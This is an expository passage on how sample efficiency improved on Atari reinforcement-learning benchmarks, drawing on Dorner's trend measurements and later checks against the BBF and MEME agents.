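Dorner also measured how quickly sample efficiency improved on Atari between 2015 and 2020. He took training curves from published papers and found how many frames each agent needed to match the median score of an earlier one. The number of frames needed to match DQN's score halved every 11 months. For the scores of three stronger agents, it halved every 10, 15 and 18 months.

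Despite this progress, the largest number of frames used to train an agent on a game rose 450-fold over the same period, from 200 million to 90 billion, doubling about every seven months. The best median score doubled roughly every 12 months when agents could use any number of frames, and every 23 months when they were limited to 200 million. Dorner takes this to mean that about half the progress in scores came from using more data.

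Even then, the trend was uneven. The best sample-efficiency result in his data is from 2018, and he found no improvement on the full set of games in 2020. Because the trend follows a median, it is also weak evidence about hard exploration games.

Later agents allow two checks on the trend. BBF, from 2023, roughly matched DQN's performance after 400,000 frames instead of 200 million. That 500-fold reduction took just over eight years, so the number of frames needed halved about every 11 months, the same rate Dorner found. MEME, from 2022, reached the human reference with 63 times fewer frames on average than Agent57, which was two and a half years older. That is a halving every five months, but Agent57 was an unusually inefficient starting point because it was designed to succeed on every game, however many frames that took.

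The two results also measure progress differently, because BBF had a fixed amount of play and MEME had a fixed score to reach. Kapturowski and colleagues warn that a limit of 400,000 frames encourages researchers to concentrate on games that are easy to explore, and they doubt that an agent starting from nothing can solve some of the harder ones within that limit. BBF's failure on Private Eye supports their view. MEME reaches the tester's score on such games, but on its slowest game it needs 900 times as much play as the tester had, which would have to be halved nearly ten more times to match the tester.

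Reasoning models that match people on unfamiliar games do not belong on this curve, because the agents in Dorner's data began each game untrained. If the models were added, the experience needed would appear to fall suddenly, partly because the count would leave out their earlier training.
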